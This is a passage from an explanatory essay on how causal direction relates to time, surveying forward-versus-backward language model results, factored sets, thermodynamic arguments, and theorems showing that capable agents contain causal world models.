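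Results from text are harder to interpret. Language models normally learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained otherwise identical models to predict the previous token from the ones after it. In theory, a perfect forward model and a perfect backward model would have the same total error, because multiplying the token probabilities in either direction gives the same probability for the whole passage.

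In practice, the backward models did slightly worse. The table shows the average error per token for models with 405 million parameters, in nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits):

| Language | Forward | Backward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

Over a 256-token passage, these differences add up to about 5.6 nats for English, so the forward model typically gives the passage a probability about 280 times higher than the backward model does. For French, the factor is about 170 million.

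Papadopoulos and colleagues found that models did better forwards than backwards in every language they tested, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese. The gap grew when the models could see more context. It nearly vanished in the smallest models, and the smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, did 0.33% better backwards. The gap stayed the same when they redid the splitting into tokens on reversed text, so the way the text was split didn't cause it.

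One explanation for the gap between forward and backward models is that prediction is computationally harder in one direction. In one experiment, each line of text contained two prime numbers followed by their product. The forward model learned to multiply fairly well. The backward model, which saw the product first, learned only 0.57 of a possible 8.98 nats about the larger prime. The product determines its prime factors, but computing them is hard.

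Simpler rules can also be harder to work out in one direction than the other. Suppose a line has 20 random bits followed by 20 bits computed from them. The first new bit copies the first old bit, and each of the others records whether two neighbouring old bits differ. Each new bit then depends on at most two old ones, but working out the last old bit requires all 20 new ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed that models learn rules with few dependencies more easily. They suggest that languages come to favour such rules in the forward direction because people have to learn languages from one another in that direction.

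That is a plausible explanation, but they tested it only on artificial languages. It also concerns the order of writing, which can differ from the order of events. "The lamp was on because she had pressed the button" mentions the effect first. If someone rewrote the arithmetic lines with the product before the primes, the backward model would become the better one, even though the multiplication was the same. A slightly lower forward error is therefore evidence about how people write, and only indirect evidence about what causes what.

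### Finite factored sets

Most of these methods start from a list of variables, and the tank example shows how much can depend on that list. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts instead from a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Any way of sorting the outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factorisation is a set of variables for which choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome.

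For example, we can sort the four outcomes of two coin tosses by the first coin, by the second coin, or by whether the coins match. Any two of these sortings form a factorisation. The four outcomes also have a trivial factorisation, a single sorting that puts each outcome in its own group. A set of six outcomes has 61 factorisations and a set of eight has 1,681, but a set of seven has only the trivial one because 7 is prime.

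The sortings in a factorisation, called factors, act like exogenous variables. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X comes no later than Y if Y's history includes all of X's. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors, and they are then independent whenever the factors are independent.

This can sometimes settle the direction between just two variables. Take the toggle lamp with uneven inputs, and suppose the log contains only the press a and the final state s'. They are correlated, so by Verma and Pearl's theorem either arrow fits. But we can also define D, which is 1 if a and s' differ and 0 if they match. D is 1 in 80% of the entries whether or not there was a press, so a and D are independent. (D is in fact the missing starting state.)

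If this independence is not a coincidence, the histories of a and D have no factors in common. Since s' and D together determine a, every factor in a's history is in the history of s' or of D. None is in D's, so all of them are in the history of s'. The press therefore comes no later than the final state. The argument doesn't work with a and s' exchanged, because s' and D are correlated.

One objection is that under reversible laws the final state determines the initial state, so the final state should supply factors just as well. This is true of the toggle when the starting state and the press are both fair coins. The press and the final state are then also independent and together determine the starting state, so a factorisation that puts the final state first fits the data equally well. With uneven inputs, however, the press and the final state are correlated, and the only nontrivial factorisation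 left is the one with the starting state and the press.

The objection is right that reversible laws alone can't single out the early factorisation. That factorisation can be identified because the early parts are independent, provided the probabilities are uneven enough to reveal it. In a gas that has been mixing for a long time, the correlations spread over so many particles that almost any small group of variables looks independent, so a learner with limited data could easily mistake late variables for factors.

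Another problem is that "before" in this theory means needing fewer independent inputs, which often matches the order of events but doesn't have to. Suppose a notebook from Monday records both the lamp's starting state and the press, and on Wednesday someone mentions only the press. Wednesday's remark has a smaller history than the notebook, so the remark counts as coming before the notebook.

### Why the independent inputs come early

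*As Time Goes By*, a commentary on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, describes his distinction between an order of time and a direction of time. An order specifies only which events lie between which others. When a ball rolls past three posts, we can use reversible mechanics to work out which post is in the middle, but not which end the ball started from. Reichenbach argued that in a world governed by reversible mechanics, we also can't tell a common cause from a common effect. Causal discovery depends on this difference, so something besides the laws of mechanics must supply it.

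Janzing (2008), in *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics*, argues that the environment supplies the asymmetry between cause and effect. A physical system constantly interacts with air molecules, light and other influences that are new to it. This noise is uncorrelated with the system before they interact, and generally correlated with it afterwards. A standard causal model makes the same assumption, since each variable has its own noise term, which is independent of the variable's causes but not of its effects.

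He illustrates this with a common cause built entirely from reversible steps:

1. Copy the state of a system Z into a blank second system, so that there are two carriers of the same information.
2. Let one carrier interact with X and some fresh noise.
3. Let the other carrier interact with Y and some different fresh noise.

X and Y end up correlated but are independent given Z. Applying the inverse steps in the opposite order, but to systems that start out independent, produces a common effect, in which X and Y both influence Z.

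By contrast, when the common-cause process runs backwards, X, Y, Z and all the noise must start out correlated in exactly the way that the steps will undo. The laws allow this, but Janzing calls it contrived because somebody would have to match the starting state to the steps that follow.

The same explanation covers time series. In his 2009 paper, Janzing models the noise as a beam of particles, each of which interacts with the system once and never returns. Particles that were independent of one another when they arrived are correlated when they leave, like the dice on Ebtekar and Hutter's conveyor belt. He counts these correlations as an increase in entropy because, in practice, nobody can gather the particles and undo the correlations. For series in which each value depends only on the previous one, he proves that the entropy produced at each step is at least as large as the amount by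 which the backward relation departs from a linear model with independent noise.

The theorem sets only a minimum for entropy production. A series with Gaussian noise can look the same in both directions even when the process behind it produces entropy. So a series in which the tests find no direction may still come from irreversible physics.

A few series also fitted better in the wrong direction. Janzing suggests that the process might not be linear in those cases. This seems reasonable, but it means a learner can't use the method safely without knowing something about the process.

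Janzing and colleagues (2015) extend the idea from noise to laws. They propose that the initial state of a system normally contains no information about the mechanism that will act on it. For example, when particles fly straight at a bumpy wall and bounce back at various angles, only their positions after the bounce contain information about the bumps.

The bumps typically make the positions less evenly spread, so the entropy of the *positions* falls. Someone who took this measurement and assumed that its entropy must rise would get the direction wrong. Checking which set of positions contains information about the wall would give the right answer. (The full description, which includes the particles' momenta, doesn't lose entropy.)

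Janzing and colleagues limit their principle to states prepared without knowledge of the mechanism. This limit is sensible, but it assumes independence at the start. They also derive the principle from the idea that things share no information unless they are causally connected. The principle can therefore help us find causal directions, but it doesn't explain causation in non-causal terms.

### What "from data alone" leaves out

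Tests can recover the direction from the inputs to the lamp without time stamps, but only because two independent coins physically set the inputs before the lamp responded. If the independence had instead held at the end of the process, the same tests would have found arrows pointing from later to earlier. They would not have detected the reversal, because they don't use information about time.

Janzing points out that at thermal equilibrium, any change from one state to another is as common as the reverse change. As with the random walk on a ring, there would then be no direction to find, even with more data or a better algorithm.

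A learner can infer the direction from cause to effect without knowing which entries came first or having any concept of time. It needs an environment whose processes have independent inputs at one end, and an assumption, such as faithfulness, that the independence it finds is not a coincidence. If it plans with the resulting graph, it will act on causes to change their effects without being told that causes come first.

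An agent at the button can provide one of the inputs by tossing a coin to decide whether to press. For the original lamp, this is enough if the starting state varies, because the presses are correlated with the later state and not with the earlier one. For a toggle lamp that is equally likely to start on or off, the presses are independent of each state taken alone. Even a million shuffled, unlabeled entries would not show which state came first, but an agent that looked at the lamp before pressing can still know.

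## What do trained agents learn about the effects of their own actions?

An agent can see a lamp before it presses a button and still not know what the button does. Many agents that act well have no separate part that makes predictions. Training adjusts only their policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. Several recent theorems show that, under certain assumptions, such a policy must still contain a model of the environment, because an outsider could work out the model from the agent's choices alone.

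### Agents that adapt to changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision to get a high score. Someone changes the environment, for example by moving an object or curing a disease, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without further practice. If it chooses optimally after every change in a large class, its choices almost always determine the causal graph of everything that affects the score, along with all the probabilities. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximation, which may leave out weak causal links.

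Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give an example that shows how this works. X and Y are each 0 or 1, and the agent scores a point if its bet matches Y. (They describe the score as a logical AND, but their numbers fit only a score for matching.)

1. Fix X at 0. The agent bets on 0, so Y is more likely to be 0 than 1.
2. Tell the agent that a lottery will now decide what happens. With probability q, someone fixes X at 0 as before. Otherwise, someone forces Y to be 1.
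3. Lower q until the agent switches its bet to 1. Here it switches at q = 5/7.

At the switch, the two bets are equally good, so q × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = ½. The unknown probability is therefore 0.7. A similar procedure with X fixed at 1 gives 0.1. Since the two figures differ, X affects Y.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition behind the general theorem. To control its score despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the direct causes affect the score, how the causes of those causes affect them, and so on.

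This theorem involves no time steps. The direction of each arrow comes from how the environment responds to changes, since fixing a cause changes its effect but fixing an effect does not change its cause. Richens and Everitt consider only changes that alter a variable without reference to any other variable, so one can describe the changes without already knowing the arrows.

However, the theorem assumes that the decision does not affect any of the environment variables that the score depends on, which seriously limits what it can show about an agent's model of its own actions. Labelling a photograph meets this condition because the label doesn't change what is in the picture, but pressing a button to get light doesn't meet it. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, gives the example of a sprinkler controller that is rewarded when the lawn is moist, so its decision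 affects the reward by changing the lawn's moisture. The theorem shows that a robust agent must know how its world works, but not that it must know what its own actions do to that world.

Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent's decisions do not affect its environment, mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expected that this assumption could be dropped. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version of their result for decisions that do affect the environment. However, the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's earlier workshop paper needs a list of the variables that the decision directly affects, and it does not recover the probabilities for those variables. For example, the list would have to include the wetness of the lawn as a variable that the sprinkler affects, and the algorithm would not recover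 how likely the sprinkler is to wet the lawn.

### Reading the effects of actions off a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal directly with actions that change the environment. They show how to recover P(next state | state, action) from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals. They make four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, which the agent sees in full, and at least two actions.
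- Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

The original lamp breaks the second assumption, because nothing switches it off. A toggle lamp meets it. Suppose the toggle's button is worn and works only 70% of the time, and we want to find this figure from the agent's behaviour. We can give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

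- Leave the button alone on the first step, and then have the lamp come on *at most* r times in ten presses of a dark lamp.
- Press the button on the first step, and then have the lamp come on *more than* r times in ten presses of a dark lamp.

The first action commits the agent to one of these bets. After that, it can only carry out the ten trials and observe the results. If r is 6, the first bet wins with probability 0.35, so a good agent presses the button. If r is 7, the first bet wins with probability 0.62, so a good agent doesn't press it. From this switch, we can infer that the button works between about 65% and 74% of the time. More trials would narrow the range.

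An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent need only succeed a tenth as often as the best one, n = 1,000 gives about the same error. So even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it maintains that success rate on very long goals. The model may still have large relative errors for transitions that rarely happen.

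Agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no useful bounds on the probabilities of an action's outcomes. To light the worn lamp on the next step, for example, an agent needs to know that pressing makes the lamp more likely to light, but not how likely.

They also tried the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. The error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The training data came from a random policy, so the actions were independent of everything else in the environment.

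*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only partly. For agents that randomise, δ must be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first action achieves the either-or goal exactly half the time, whatever the probabilities are. That success rate is therefore no evidence that the agent knows the probabilities.

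In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average and asks whether the recovered table is causal. The table is causal if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, but Nayebi has to assume this separately. The assumption is reasonable when the agent chooses based on the state it sees, because then nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome.

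Even a causal table doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a lamp comes on half the time whether or not anyone presses the button. The table is the same whether one hidden coin decides both cases, so that pressing never makes a difference, or each case has its own coin, so that pressing makes a difference half the time.

### Where the theorem assumes an order

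The proof takes the order of events as given. The environment supplies that order by receiving a state and an action and returning a next state. Whoever sets the goals relies on this order, because the goals refer to time only as "now", "next" and "eventually", and a sequence of sub-goals has to happen in the stated order.

The method would not work for goals about the past. Suppose we asked the agent to make the lamp *have been* dark one step ago. The agent has already seen that state, so all its options are equally good, and we can't infer any probability from its choice.

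The assumption that the probabilities stay the same also favours the forward direction. When a lamp is lit after a press of the worn toggle, the probability that it was dark before the press is 1 if the agent presses only when the lamp is dark, but 0.7 if it presses equally often when the lamp is dark and when it is lit. An agent with many goals will press in different patterns, so the backward table changes with the goal while the forward table does not. A toggle that always works is an exception, because its table is the same in both directions.

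The order of time steps also gives information about causal direction that the recovered table alone doesn't. If X affects Y within a single time step, the table will almost always be equally consistent with Y affecting X. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

They also caution that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The policy contains enough information to reconstruct the table, but the agent may never consult anything like a table.

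### When the record misleads

These theorems concern agents that are already competent, not how agents become competent. While an agent is learning, it matters whose actions it learns from. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes online learning, in which the agent learns through interaction, from off-policy learning, in which it learns from data that another policy produced.

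In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a problem they called "causal confusion", which can arise when a program learns to drive by imitating a person. Suppose the program can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many video frames, so the light is an excellent predictor of whether the driver will brake in the next frame. The program may learn to brake when the light is on and never learn to brake for pedestrians. Correct time stamps don't prevent this, because the light comes on before the rest of the braking.

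In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described a related problem in sequence models, which learn to continue a record of observations and actions. Suppose such a model is trained on the habitual presser's log but gets no observation of the lamp when it acts. If it produces a press, that press becomes part of the record it is continuing. In the training data, the lamp was always on before a press, so the model treats its own press as evidence that the lamp was already on. It assigns this a probability of 1, although the true probability is still ½.

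Ortega and colleagues addressed this problem by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model learns from what follows an action but not from the fact that it took the action. Ramsey thought that a person deciding what to do likewise regards the choice as irrelevant to the past. A sequence model doesn't do this automatically, but it can learn to do so from a log of its own blind presses, because the lamp would have been on beforehand only half the time.

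*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies similar mistakes in agents that use a language model to operate several connected services. For example, a shop's records might show that shipments usually follow payment updates, but not what happens if the agent changes a payment itself. Song and Cai prove that if something hidden affects both the action and the outcome, even the best predictor of the logs will make errors about interventions that more logs of the same kind can't remove. Cheryl's hidden potassium deficiency causes the same problem for predictions from any record of her bananas and migraines.

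The program looks for cases where an action in one service is repeatedly followed by a change in another, and uses the direction and delay to draw an arrow. The order therefore comes from the time stamps. If there are ten true links, about 53 trials per link are enough to find them all with 95% probability, provided the action occurs in a fifth of the trials and the program detects half of the responses. This guarantee covers only missed links. Coincidences could still add false links, because the theorem's rule accepts a link after one positive trial.

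The causal model helped most with structured tools, where one step determines which later steps are valid. In dialogue and storytelling, it helped when the information was in a form the agent could use when it made a decision. This suggests that an agent needs more than a causal model.

### Noise in the demonstrations

Randomness in the training data may matter more than an explicit causal graph. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) trained world models on records of several expert agents that had to coordinate. They replaced the experts' actions with random ones in a fraction σ of cases. If the same were done to the habitual presser, with σ = 0.02 and a fair coin deciding whether each random action is a press, the habit would be broken one time in a hundred.

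As σ rose, the models predicted more accurately what would happen when the agents behaved differently. For deliberately hostile behaviour, the error fell by a factor of up to about 100. Ghosh and colleagues also used an algorithm to draw a causal graph from the logs, and restricted some models to its arrows. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs correlated with better predictions, but only because more randomness improved both. Among models with the same σ, the correlation disappeared.

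Models without a graph did as well as those with one when they could see everything. The graph helped when agents saw only part of the environment or when its layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none. The graph's arrows ran from earlier time steps to later ones, so here too the direction came from the time stamps.

Ghosh and colleagues say the random actions help by removing the hidden influence of the agents' intentions. But in their equations, intentions affect the next state only through the agents' actions, so a model given the whole state and every action has no hidden influence to remove. The random actions probably help in a simpler way, by adding data on what happens when agents do things that experts never do, which is the kind of data the original lamp log lacked.

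### Learning to experiment by watching

A learner that only reads records can do much better if they include experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, with a new random causal graph in every episode. Each episode has two phases:

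1. The agent has five steps, enough to set each variable once and see what happens to the others.
2. A cue names one variable, and the agent earns a reward for making it as large as possible.

An expert program produced the training data by testing every variable and then choosing the best action. The learner was trained only to imitate this program. In all the training graphs, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test graphs, E depended most strongly on D, either directly or through other variables. The learner therefore had to discover and use an effect that had never appeared in its training.

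The learner earned close to the highest possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of several simpler strategies. One repeats whichever action gave the target its highest value in the first phase. Another picks the action that changed the target most, and reverses it if the target fell. Two others use only correlations. The learner's choices matched the best strategy significantly more closely than they matched any of these.

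In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the learner correctly tested only those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. It had to run the experiments itself at test time, because observing the new system was not enough.

The expert set the variables from outside, so the data were full of interventions even though the learner performed none of them. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn causes from correlations alone. The new finding is that the learner picked up a method for finding causes, not only a list of them. The designers supplied the temporal order, because the agent's input shows the values before and after each intervention, and the expert always experiments before it pursues the goal.

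Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after reading a few examples with explanations. In other tests, explanations let agents generalise correctly from data in which two possible causes always occurred together. A note that read "the button turns the lamp on" would likewise resolve the ambiguity in the lamp log under the strict habit.

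An agent that experiments during its training can also choose what to test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) designed such an agent in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, for environments where some causal links hold only in certain states, as when pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. The agent earns a bonus for reaching states where it is unsure of the causal graph. It then sets a variable and observes what changes on the next step, so the order of cause and effect comes from the simulator's time steps.

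In one simulated task, this agent predicted unfamiliar states correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for a version that didn't check links by intervening. With a chain-shaped graph, the checks made little difference (52% versus 50%). Results varied considerably from run to run. Zhao and colleagues also show that experiments can determine the direction of every link if, for each link, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. For example, such experiments can distinguish a → b → c from its reverse, which observation alone can't do.

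### Actions inferred from video

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people now use "world model" for predictors of an environment's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. An action-conditioned model takes the action as one of its inputs and is trained on recorded triples of state, action and next state, so the recording system supplies the temporal order.

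Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, want world models to represent what an action causes, and propose defining an agent's actions as interventions. But writing do(a) instead of a in a log of someone else's choices doesn't remove the influence of what that person knew on those choices.

Most video comes with no record of actions, so some models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie (2024), infer them. During training, one part of Genie compares earlier frames with the next one and summarises the change as one of eight codes. Another part learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. After training, a player can choose a code at each step, much like pressing a button on a game controller.

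The order of the frames determines which state counts as the next one, but nothing in the video marks which changes somebody chose. If a version with only two codes were trained on films of a lamp with a toggle that always works, the codes would come to mean "changed" and "did not change", which would match the presses exactly. With the original lamp, a press when the light is already on changes nothing, so the codes would miss that press.

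The worn toggle causes a more misleading error. A failed press looks the same as no press, so the model, which infers each action from its result, overestimates the player's control. In the model, choosing "changed" lights the lamp every time, although the real button works only 70% of the time.

Reversing the film would make things worse. The only visible change in a reversed film of the original lamp is from on to off, so the model would give the player a way to switch off a lamp that nobody can switch off.

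### Experience in reverse

In 2023, Brett Barkley, Amy Zhang and David Fridovich-Keil doubled an agent's training data by adding a time-reversed copy of each step. This could speed up learning in simulated tasks without friction or contact, but in more realistic ones it sometimes made learning much worse. We can see why from the lamps. If a press turns the toggle lamp on, the reversed copy has a press turning it off, which is true of the toggle but would be false of the original lamp.

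In each added step, the agent still acts in one state and arrives in another, so this doesn't teach it to act on the past. The method relies on the environment having the same rules in both directions.

Agents can also learn to plan in environments that have this symmetry. Every turn of a Rubik's cube has an inverse, so a film of random turns on a well-scrambled cube looks the same played forwards or backwards. DeepCubeA, a 2019 program, learned to solve the cube by practising on positions its developers made by scrambling a solved one. It considers a turn and then evaluates the position that would result. The developers gave it the rules of the cube and this order of calculation, so it didn't have to learn either.

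None of these experiments tests the most direct case, in which all of an agent's records run backwards and it then has to act. The planner that learned from a reversed lamp log suggests what would happen. It pressed the button to turn off a lit lamp. Under its model, each press had a ½ chance of turning the lamp off, so the chance of ten presses in a row leaving it on was only 1 in 1,024.

If the agent kept learning from its own steps, it would soon correct the model, even without discovering that the log was backwards. It might equally well conclude that someone had replaced the lamp. If the toggle always worked, the agent would learn the right rule from the reversed log from the start and have no reason to suspect a problem.
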